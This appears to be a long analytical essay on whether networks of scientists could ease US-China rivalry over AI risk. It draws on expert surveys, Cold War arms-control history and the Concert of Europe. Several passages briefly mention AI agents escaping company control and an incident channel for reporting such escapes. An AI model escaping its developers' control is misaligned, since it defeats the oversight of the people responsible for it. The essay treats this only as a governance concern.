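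The two results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster has a 5% chance of happening and still worry most about something else. The UCL team also counted "alignment and control" separately, at another 4% of answers, so the 3% figure somewhat understates concern about losing control. A leader deciding how much to spend on a danger needs to know how likely it is, and the AI Impacts question comes closer to asking that, although the answers depend heavily on wording.

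Other surveys report higher numbers because they cover smaller disasters, so they provide little evidence about the risk of human extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, including people who work on AI safety, such as Ben Bucknall. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe over the next five years from AI with dangerous capabilities if governments and companies carried on as usual. But the survey counted any loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cause that much damage. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert estimate of 62% for an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

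*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Reading that research might make them worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read it, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

Most of these surveys predate the events of 2026. In October of that year, Cybernews polled 103 researchers and found that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. This is not clearly different from the 34% of 2024, because a sample that small can be off by nearly ten points by chance.

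### Chinese and Western respondents

Good comparisons between Chinese and Western researchers are scarce. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had studied in Asia gave the worst outcomes a median probability of 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe, but Asia includes India, Japan and Korea as well as China. The UCL survey reached about 300 people working in China, but only in English.

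In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), people who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A professor from China said that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". The paper describes its international evidence as limited, and a researcher can dismiss an intelligence explosion while fearing other ways of losing control of AI.

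*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compared public statements and found that experts in both countries seemed to share an understanding of some concrete safety problems. But people who make public statements about extreme risks are not typical of their field, and the same is true of those who signed the IDAIS statements.

Polls of other groups find the Chinese more optimistic about AI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80% thought AI would do more good than harm. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites polling in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents, but fewer than 45% of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. People who are optimistic about AI may still fear it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, nearly half of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad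 ones still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

So neither government can look up what the other's researchers believe. The organisers of the unofficial dialogues could reduce this ignorance fairly cheaply by running the same survey in both countries, with carefully translated questions and a sample not chosen for its views.

### Scientists who work for competing companies

The four Soviet bomb scientists who wrote the secret warning of 1954 got it to Khrushchev within days because they worked for his government. Secrecy laws kept them from telling foreigners but not their own leaders. A researcher at an AI company who finds something alarming reports it to managers, and the government may hear of it only if the company chooses or is legally required to pass it on.

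Managers have reasons to tone down bad news. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. This is one man's account of conversations that outsiders can't check, and he had just fallen out with the industry.

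Contracts have also discouraged researchers from speaking openly. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press exposed it. California now protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but this protection does not extend to speaking frankly with Chinese counterparts.

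Companies also issue warnings, and officials have to decide how much to believe them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. He expects the company to warn him 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 60% of the time if it is not, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. A warning then raises his estimate only to 27%. Suppose also that a researcher would resign in protest 30% of the time if the model were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were not. A resignation alone would raise the official's estimate to 60%, because a researcher is unlikely to give up his job over a safe model. However, a researcher who resigns also loses access to the company's next model.

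This loss of access matters more for AI researchers than it did for physicists. Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York could leave government posts and still speak with authority about missile defence for years, because the basic problems changed slowly. An AI researcher's inside knowledge may be out of date within months. The professors who lead IDAIS are independent of the AI companies but have not built the newest systems, which are developed by people who work for those companies.

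Rivalry between countries adds to the difficulty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on safety grounds in a September 2026 essay. He also wrote there that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that his call for a slowdown was an attempt to protect the US lead.

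The proposed incident channel doesn't include companies either. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that this was a key gap. A company would usually be the first to know that its agents had escaped, so the channel's speed will depend on how quickly the company tells its government.

### What others can see

The test ban experts found it easier to detect a tremor than to tell whether a bomb had caused it. Training runs are even harder to identify. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power lines, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. A government cannot stop a nuclear test from shaking the ground, but a company can finish training a dangerous model and leave outsiders nothing to record except its electricity use.

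The first arms agreements limited what each side could observe for itself, such as missile launchers. An AI agreement of the same kind might limit large data centres or the number of advanced chips. It would not limit progress from better methods on the same chips, much as the 1972 limit on launchers did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

Stricter limits would need inspectors inside data centres, or chips that record what they were used for without revealing a company's secrets. In Venice in 2024, the IDAIS scientists asked for research on such methods. Until these methods are ready, the two governments can more easily make agreements about events that outsiders notice, such as a break-in by AI agents.

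### Less time

Eight years passed between the Udaipur conference, where the Americans argued against missile defence, and the ABM Treaty. That pace would probably be too slow for AI, judging by the AI Impacts surveys. In 2016, AI researchers thought it would take 45 years to reach an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but by December 2024 their estimate had fallen to 18 years. The results of the 2024 survey appeared 21 months later, when some of the answers were probably already out of date.

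Governments have also moved faster. The United States and China set up a regular dialogue within six months of the appearance of Claude Mythos, but they had agreed only to talk, and limits would take longer. Officials can arrange a meeting in weeks, but persuasion can take longer. The Soviet scientist who seems to have changed his mind about missile defence in 1964 did so over most of a year and several conversations. Talks that started in 2019, before they seemed urgent, therefore have an advantage over new ones.

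AI incidents also unfold faster. Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing centre that holds talks with Brookings, warns that AI systems leave little time to assess an event, so one side may mistake a failure for a deliberate act. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, but they at least knew immediately that the bombs were American.

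### What AI researchers can share

AI researchers can also check some of a rival country's claims without asking permission, an advantage that weapons designers and the seismologists of 1959 lacked. American and Soviet physicists could not exchange warheads for testing, but the Fudan team in Shanghai downloaded Meta's Llama and tested it on one of the IDAIS red lines. American evaluators have done the same with Chinese models.

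Chinese and Western scientists also wrote the Singapore research priorities together, and both groups contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Many studied or worked in the same places. Andrew Yao taught at Stanford and Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin spent years at Microsoft. The Chinese physicists Zhou Peiyuan and Zhu Guangya, who took part in the earlier exchanges, had also studied in America, but the Party still decided whom they could meet and what they could say.

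Engineers in both countries can learn from security failures without accepting anyone's forecast about superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack took place on a platform that developers around the world use. In September 2026, American researchers used AI to expose a flaw in WeChat, an app with more than 800 million Chinese users, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. But a disclosed flaw can also look like a threat, since whoever found it could have used it.

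AI research is becoming less open. Portfolio reports that frontier companies publish less and less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so the survey probably underrepresents their staff. The UCL team also warns that AI research is moving rapidly into private hands. If this continues, AI researchers' advantage in openness over the nuclear scientists will be smallest for the most capable systems.

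### What restricts exchange

Under American export controls, scientists can talk to foreigners, but telling them about controlled technology can count as an export. Published research is generally exempt, so a cautious company lawyer will advise staff to say only what is already in print. In 2025 the US government also put the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The heads of both had supported the IDAIS red lines.

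Travel has also become harder. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it links to China's military. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or that Americans would detain them. IDAIS has held its five meetings in Britain, China and Italy, which spares Chinese participants a trip to the United States but makes it harder for American officials to attend.

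Accusations of copying are the newest obstacle to dialogue with Chinese AI developers. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, which means training other models on their answers. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, and China called the accusation "groundless". Whether or not the accusation is true, it makes inviting a DeepSeek engineer harder to defend in Washington, and IDAIS already lacked signatures from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

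### The case against the dialogues

Critics in Washington fear that American participants will give away knowledge that helps China catch up. The danger is real for some subjects, since a rival can learn what to look for from a detailed test for weapons expertise. But if the accusations of distillation are right, the knowledge leaked through publicly sold products, not seminars. Ending the seminars would not stop such leaks, just as closing the nuclear laboratories' exchange after the Cox Report did not recover any stolen designs.

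Some former officials argue that the talks benefit American intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, as saying that talking shows Washington where China is going with AI, and that cutting contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade American sceptics, but it also gives Chinese security officials a strong reason to keep their best scientists at home.

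Another objection is that friendly Chinese participants give Westerners a false idea of what Beijing wants. The nuclear record supports this worry. Soviet doctors misled Matthew Meselson about anthrax, and Chinese participants suggested in 1988 that Beijing was readier for arms control talks than it proved to be. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggests an approach that depends less on sincerity, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces AI risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Scientists could still exchange methods without anyone having to trust a promise. But parallel efforts don't remove the temptation to race, because a government that spends time on safety may still fall behind one that doesn't.

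Critics also say that the dialogues serve Chinese diplomacy. The clearest support comes from a Chinese source, Tsinghua CISS, which describes China's slogan that AI safety is a global public good as part of a narrative that challenges Western dominance. Western scientists signed statements containing that phrase at Oxford and Venice. They probably meant only that everybody benefits from safer systems, which is true. CISS also says that American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley's companies look like essential partners in controlling the danger. Both phrases serve someone's interests, so neither government can dismiss the other's wording for that reason alone.

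Scientists who ask the American and Chinese governments for an AI slowdown can expect each to suspect them of helping the other. Leia Wang, a scholar at Carnegie, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls to slow down as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that only China was happy about it.

People who work on the exchanges have responded by proposing more limited steps. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that a coordinated slowdown or a grand agreement might be the wrong way to approach China. She proposed sharing good practice in cybersecurity, keeping AI out of terrorists' hands and opening low-level technical talks between the governments. Tsinghua CISS says that unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts have continued quietly for years despite the tension. These limited steps require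 few concessions and little trust, but they leave each country to decide for itself how much risk of losing control of AI to accept.

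## Can scientists' networks replace elite solidarity?

The monarchs and ministers who ran the Concert of Europe after 1815 decided on war and peace themselves, met often and expected to go on dealing with one another for years. Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, describes the Concert as an agreement among the great powers' elite statesmen to follow certain rules in their relations. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia made the first rules, and France joined them in 1818. Scientists have none of the statesmen's powers. Whether their networks could still replace the statesmen's solidarity depends on what that solidarity contributed and how much of the peace it explains.

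### What solidarity gave the Concert

The statesmen feared war and revolution together because they thought each could cause the other. According to Jervis, this made it dangerous for a ruler to humiliate a rival regime, since its subjects might overthrow it and the revolt might spread to his own country. For the same reason, governments largely gave up the old practice of stirring up rebellion in unfriendly states. When one statesman seemed to threaten to do this, others protested that he was breaking a pledge among the great powers. As late as 1854 the king of Prussia wrote that he would fight to save Austria from revolution "from pure love of Prussia".

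They also knew a good deal about one another's intentions. A treaty of November 1815 provided for regular meetings, and Lascurettes lists 26 congresses and conferences over the following century. Governments often told each other their plans, even when they expected objections, and so gave up the advantage of surprise. They negotiated jointly with outsiders such as Turkey, partly so each could see that the others were not making private gains.

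The people who made promises at the early congresses had the authority to keep them. They included Tsar Alexander I of Russia, the Austrian foreign minister Klemens von Metternich and the British foreign secretary Viscount Castlereagh.

In treaty after treaty, the powers promised not to seek territory or exclusive influence for themselves, and breaking these promises brought some shame. Jervis concedes that the promises may have become a ritual, but he thinks the rules had acquired a moral value of their own and nobody could break them lightly. Müller (2019), in *The Concert of Europe*, adds that a power that broke the rules usually lost its peers' support.

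Finally, some of these men stayed in office for decades. Metternich helped make the 1815 settlement and fell only in the revolutions of 1848. Lascurettes argues that those revolutions removed the last of the founders and brought in leaders who had little experience of the Concert, did not trust one another and had to pay more attention to their own publics. Müller gives more credit to the professional diplomats, who preserved knowledge of how the Concert worked when ministers changed.

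There were limits to how close these people were. In 1820 Castlereagh refused to treat every revolution as the Concert's business. His successor, George Canning, said that conferences were "useless if we are in agreement, dangerous if we are not". After 1822 the leading ministers mostly stopped meeting in person and sent ambassadors instead. The powers also often threatened one another at the meetings, though they seldom carried out the threats.

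### Whether solidarity kept the peace

Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, explains the peace without appealing to elite solidarity. On his account, the settlement satisfied the strongest powers, Britain and Russia, and surrounded the less satisfied ones, France and Prussia, with states that had both the motive and the strength to resist them. Governments wanted the same things as in the warlike 18th century but had less to gain by fighting.

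Other scholars think more had changed. Slantchev cites Henry Kissinger, who emphasised the legitimacy of the whole system in his work on the Congress of Vienna, written a decade before he joined Doty's group in Moscow. The historian Paul Schroeder went furthest, arguing that what the states themselves wanted had changed. Jervis stresses the memory of the Napoleonic Wars and the bonds among the victors. Jennifer Mitzen, in *Power in Concert* (2013), gives most weight to public promises. She argues that governments that have committed themselves jointly and expect to meet again begin "to talk as if obligated" and find it harder to change course. They need not be similar or feel any solidarity for this to happen.

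The crisis of 1840 fits several of these theories. France backed Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, against the Turkish sultan, and the other four powers signed an agreement against him without telling France. The French government mobilised nearly half a million men. King Louis-Philippe then refused to fight, saying that he "would abdicate a thousand times rather than consent to it", and replaced his prime minister. Slantchev interprets the crisis as a French bluff that failed against a stronger coalition. But Louis-Philippe also had reason to fear that a war would start a revolution, since he had come to power through one himself.

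Slantchev has better evidence in two crises over the duchy of Schleswig, which Denmark and the German states both claimed. In 1848 Russia, backed by Britain and France, warned Prussia not to invade Denmark, and the Prussian king sought an armistice. In 1864, after defeat in the Crimean War had turned Russia away from European affairs, Prussia and Austria drove the Danes out. The 1848 warning worked even though Metternich had already lost power, so it did not depend on the founders' friendship. The comparison is imperfect because Prussia also had a new king and a much bolder government by 1864.

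The Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, in which Britain and France fought Russia, is the hardest case for the view that solidarity kept the peace. A few years earlier, Tsar Nicholas I had sent troops to help the Austrian emperor crush a revolt in Hungary. Slantchev suggests that this may have led Nicholas to count on Austrian support when he moved against Turkey. Instead, Austria forced his army out of the lands along the lower Danube. If Nicholas did rely on the emperor's gratitude, solidarity made him more reckless.

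Lascurettes can answer that solidarity had already decayed by then and that the war was a symptom. Müller even counts the war as a kind of success, because two members of the Concert fought to punish a third that had dropped its restraint. This stretches the idea of success a long way, since the Concert's main purpose was to keep its members from fighting one another. Mitzen argues that the powers failed to commit themselves publicly to stability, which they had done in a similar crisis in the 1820s. Osiander, who reviewed her book, asks why they failed and wonders whether they had simply become less worried about the system's stability.

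Elite solidarity probably made crises easier to settle, but it depended on an arrangement that the strongest powers already wanted to keep. If scientists' networks replaced that solidarity, they would be a useful aid to peace, but they could not supply the arrangement.

### How scientists compare with the statesmen

| What the statesmen had | What scientists have done | Where scientists fall short |
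|---|---|---|
| A common fear | Warned of fallout, nuclear winter and loss of control over AI | Leaders may prefer other experts |
| Knowledge of intentions | Compared views in private, and took readings beside the Soviet test site | They rarely know their own government's orders or secret programmes |
| Authority to commit the state | Nothing comparable | A ruler may mistake a private hint for an official offer, as Khrushchev perhaps did in 1962 |
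| Shame for breaking faith | Boycotted Soviet colleagues after Sakharov's banishment | A boycott costs a government little and closes the channel |
| Long service | Kept some networks going for decades | Their access can end with a change of leader or a few deaths |

Soviet scientists sometimes knew very little about their government's intentions. At a conference in 1994, Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled the negotiations for the second strategic arms treaty, SALT II. He said that knowledgeable people had sent papers on arms control to the Central Committee, but "practically nobody read them". He added that scientists knew nothing of the negotiating position and could not see diplomatic telegrams. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that Soviet intellectuals generally did not even know the characteristics of their own country's weapons.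 *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations* (Alecsandru, 2020) quotes both men.

Dobrynin was a diplomat and may have undervalued his rivals for influence. He was also describing the late 1970s, after the deaths of Artsimovich and Millionshchikov, who had been much better connected. But if he was even partly right, Soviet scientists often had to guess when American physicists asked them what Moscow intended.

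Scientists have one clear advantage over the old statesmen, in that they can explain what a new weapon does and which limits would make a difference. Müller points out that the Concert never found a way to deal with arms races. Russia, which was behind in technology, proposed some limits, but Britain in particular resisted them, and the arms competition helped to destroy the Concert before the First World War. New weapons changed too fast for diplomats who were used to bargaining over provinces.

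### The case for substitution

The argument that scientists' networks could take the place of elite solidarity has five premises:

1. A concert needs shared fear and mutual assurance, and its leaders need not belong to one class.
2. Scientists from rival states can agree about a danger.
3. Leaders will adopt the scientists' view.
4. Each leader will know that the other has adopted it.
5. Leaders who share a fear, and know that they share it, will restrain themselves.

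#### Fear without kinship

The ABM Treaty is good evidence for the first premise. The American and Soviet leaders who signed it did not belong to one class, and each hoped the other's political system would eventually disappear. The Concert included both liberal and conservative governments. Mitzen's theory also supports the premise, since it requires only that rivals make joint promises in public and expect to meet again.

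However, an arms treaty involves much less cooperation than a concert. The powers of 1815 passed up chances to exploit one another's weakness across Europe, while the superpowers limited one kind of weapon and competed over almost everything else. Jervis thinks the superpowers could manage without a concert because nuclear weapons let each protect its core interests alone.

Those who think scientists' networks can replace elite solidarity could reply that controlling a dangerous technology does not require a full concert of powers, and that several narrow agreements might be enough. This is reasonable, but it gives up the larger claim. It implies only that scientists could help rivals avoid particular disasters while the rivalry went on much as before.

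#### Agreement among scientists

The second premise is the safest of the five. Scientists from rival states agreed in 1958 on how to detect most nuclear tests, and Chinese and Western researchers have signed several joint warnings about AI. Its main weakness is that such agreements can break down when they start to matter for a treaty. The test ban experts divided along national lines in 1959, as soon as the data had military consequences.

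Lascurettes draws a lesson from the Concert of Europe, whose members in 1815 agreed first on procedures, such as when to meet and whom to consult, and left many disputes of substance for later. Scientists could likewise agree on how to test a model before anyone knows which country's model will fail. This might help, but only to a limited extent, since the test ban experts had also agreed on their instruments beforehand.

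#### Whether leaders listen

The third premise is the weakest. Leaders choose their scientists, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, who promoted biological weapons to the Soviet leadership, was as eminent as any of the scientists who warned against missile defence. Someone in government usually sees a new technology as an opportunity and can find a scientist who agrees.

The best reply is Haas's point that leaders look for experts after a shock. Scientists who have spent years preparing an explanation can then supply it, roughly as Velikhov did for Gorbachev. But after its own shock in the spring of 2026, when new models threatened the banks, the Trump administration turned mainly to the companies. Scientists cannot control when a shock comes or who is in power when it does. Metternich and Castlereagh did not have this difficulty, because they made the decisions themselves.

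#### Whether each side knows

Even a well-informed scientist can report only what he thinks his leader believes. A message that is too convincing may also do harm because, as Jervis points out, a state may cheat if it thinks its partner has no choice but to cooperate. In the late 1840s the French prime minister expected Britain to tolerate French ambitions in Spain because he thought the British elite would not accept a lasting break. Many British people made the same assumption about France, and the dispute ended the two countries' good relations.

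Something similar may have happened in the Cold War. The United States reduced its spending on strategic weapons from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. Jervis thinks that Soviet leaders probably attributed the cuts to the cost of the Vietnam War and to public opposition, and so saw no reason to hold back in return. A leader who hears from scientists that his rival is terrified of AI could likewise conclude that the rival will slow down whatever anyone else does.

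A scientist can try to prevent this by reporting his government's fear together with its condition for holding back, which is that the other government does the same. Rulers are more likely to believe an act that requires a sacrifice. When Gorbachev let American seismologists work beside his main test site, he gave Washington better evidence of his intentions than any academician's assurance could have.

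#### Whether shared fear is enough

A simple calculation shows what shame and long service did for the Concert, and when fear could replace them. Suppose two leaders each gain 4 points a year while both limit a weapon. One who cheats gains 5 a year until the other finds out, after which both enter an arms race and gain 2 a year. Each year, the two leaders have an 80% chance of facing each other again the next year, and neither cares what happens once they no longer do.

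Keeping the agreement is then worth 20 points on average. Cheating is worth 13 if the rival discovers it after one year, but slightly more than 20 if it stays hidden for five. Shorter careers make cheating more tempting. If the leaders have only a 50% chance of facing each other again, keeping the agreement is worth 8 points, and a leader who can hide his cheating for two years gets 8.5.

Suppose scientists convince a leader that the weapon endangers even a state that has it alone, so that cheating brings him only 3 points a year. He then loses by cheating, no matter how long he can hide it or how soon he leaves office. He doesn't need shame or fear of punishment to restrain him, only some assurance that his rival is also holding back. This is the best argument that scientists' networks can replace elite solidarity, because it describes something scientists could do that Metternich's dinners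 could not.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much depends on leaders believing that a danger is shared. Soviet leaders saw these weapons as an advantage rather than a shared danger, so they broke the treaty they had signed. Foreign scientists could not shame them for it because nobody could prove the breach.

AI is likely to tempt leaders in the same way. Scientists may persuade a leader that a badly controlled system is dangerous without persuading him that his own country would control it badly. He would then want to be more careful than his rival and still build the system first.

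In Slantchev's theory, a stable agreement has to satisfy the powerful states or deter the dissatisfied ones. A freeze on the most advanced AI systems would preserve an American lead, so Beijing might want to break it even if it shared the fear behind it. The victors of 1815 dealt with a similar problem partly by offering France lenient terms and a seat at their meetings. Scientists could suggest terms that both countries could accept, but only the governments could offer them.

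### AI misuse and the fear of revolution

AI scientists have recently turned their attention to misuse by non-state actors, as in the London Declaration of April 2026. This gives governments an enemy they can all condemn, as revolutionaries were for the Concert's rulers. Both dangers come from people outside the circle of great powers. A pathogen or computer worm released in one country could reach its rival, much as rulers in 1820 expected a revolt in Naples to spread.

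A common outside threat has helped nuclear rivals cooperate before. In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) studied three American attempts to work with the Soviet Union on nuclear risks. The one that lasted concerned the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. In the early 1960s Washington was planning a nuclear-armed NATO force, which Moscow feared would bring West Germany closer to the bomb. Between 1964 and 1966 the two governments worked out an understanding that preserved existing NATO arrangements and denied West Germany its own nuclear weapons. This understanding opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

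McDonnell concludes that such cooperation is more likely when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, leaders think long term, and cheating is hard to hide. Three cases cannot prove a general rule, but the first condition fits AI misuse well, because neither government falls behind the other if both keep AI out of terrorists' hands.

The comparison with revolution is also discouraging because the great powers never agreed on which revolutions were dangerous. In 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they could use force to restore a government overthrown by revolution if the change threatened other states. Castlereagh rejected this as a general rule and wanted to judge each case by the danger to neighbouring states. The London Declaration may leave room for similar disagreement because its English and Chinese versions define non-state actors differently. One government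 could ask for help against a hacker whom the other considered a dissident or had secretly hired.

Governments also have reason to tolerate people who misuse AI only against their rivals. Jervis notes that states have often welcomed unrest in a neighbour's territory because it weakened the neighbour. After 1815 they held back when they thought the unrest would spread to them. An attack that empties a rival's banks may not spread in the same way, so a pledge not to shelter such attackers would be harder to keep than a pledge on pandemics.

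The fears differ most in how they affect rivalry among the great powers. The rulers of 1815 believed that a war between them could bring on revolution, so fear of revolution gave them a reason not to fight one another. Fear of nuclear proliferation did not restrain the superpowers' own arsenals, which kept growing after 1968. A government can fear AI in the hands of terrorists while racing its rival to develop it, and may even use that fear to justify the race.

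Fear of misuse would restrain the race only if leaders believed that the race was helping terrorists. It plausibly is, because companies in a hurry may release models with weak safeguards or protect them badly against theft, and a criminal can use whichever country's systems are less well protected. If scientists could measure how much haste adds to the danger, they would give leaders a reason for restraint much closer to the one Metternich's generation had, which a general warning about terrorists will not do.

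### What could supply the rest

Verification could partly replace the shame that restrained states in the Concert, because it shortens the time a cheat can expect to stay hidden. McDonnell recommends inspections that are intrusive enough to discover cheating in time, but not so intrusive that they become a way of spying. These two demands conflict, as negotiators found in SALT II with the radio signals that missiles send back during test flights. The Americans wanted to read the signals to check compliance, but the Soviets encrypted some of them. The treaty banned encryption only where it would impede verification, and the Americans left this condition vague to avoid revealing what they could intercept.

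Inspections of data centres would need a similar compromise, and the tools are much less mature. Scientists are needed to design these tools, and they might contribute more by doing so than by repeating their warnings.

Standing official bodies, such as the Standing Consultative Commission under the SALT agreements, could provide authority and some continuity of service. Jervis writes that one side sometimes stopped or changed an activity after the other complained about it. But he thinks the commission apparently did not improve either government's understanding of the other's general interests, whereas the Concert's meetings may have done so. Technical committees can explain specific matters, such as the location of a radar, but they seldom learn about the other leader's aims for the next decade.

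The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 could grow into a commission of this kind. It would help if the same officials stayed in their posts for several years and scientists advised them regularly. Officials would then have someone to ask whether an incident was an accident, and the scientists would know that officials were reading their papers.

Ties among negotiators come closer to the old solidarity. Ralph Earle, the chief American negotiator in the later stages of SALT II, recalled that his first Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, would leaf through his notes in private meetings and read out a reply. Semenov's successor, Viktor Karpov, spoke more freely, and he and Earle made better progress. Thomas Graham, the American delegation's legal adviser, recalled that Karpov once agreed to exchange concessions and delivered his, but Washington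 then failed to deliver its own. Karpov's deputy accused Graham of deception, but Karpov went on negotiating.

Alecsandru takes such episodes as evidence that trust between the chief negotiators made agreement on verification possible. That trust may have helped, but the account relies heavily on American recollections, and both governments wanted a treaty. Graham's story also shows that trust between negotiators had limits, since Karpov could deliver only because Moscow let him, and Graham could not get Washington to deliver. Both sides still observed the unratified treaty.

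Military officers know how their forces would respond in a crisis and have orders that scientists never see. Regular contact between American and Chinese officers could reduce the risk that one side mistakes a malfunction for an attack. But officers are less likely than scientists to press for limits on AI, because they also have a duty to win.

The heads of AI companies can delay a model or stop training it without waiting for a treaty, which neither scientists nor diplomats can do. They may also be AI's closest equivalent to the old ruling class, because they are a small group who understand one another's problems and could all be ruined by the same disaster. If American and Chinese executives met regularly, they could agree on how to report an escaped agent or when to warn a competitor about a security flaw.

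Solidarity among executives would need watching, however. The Concert's rulers looked after one another's interests at the expense of people who had no say, and Müller notes that they ignored or suppressed the wishes of the Poles. Executives who trusted one another might work together to resist regulation or divide up markets. They also answer to investors, and their governments could forbid contact between them at any time.

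Other countries could partly make up for the lack of solidarity between two rivals. Jervis thinks a concert works better with more than two major powers, because the others can help a state that has been cheated and oppose the cheater. No country could do this for the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945, and few could do it now for the United States and China. But Britain, Japan or the European Union could test AI models, publish evidence of a broken promise and refuse to buy from the country that broke it.

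Winning public support may be the one thing scientists can do better than the Concert's founders. Castlereagh's cooperation with foreign rulers made him so unpopular that onlookers hissed at his coffin. Lascurettes suggests that leaders who want to work with rivals must either win over the public or shield their talks from it. Shielding talks is harder for an elected government now than it was in 1815. A politician who signs a deal with a rival will need someone to explain why it makes the country safer, and a respected scientist can do that on television.
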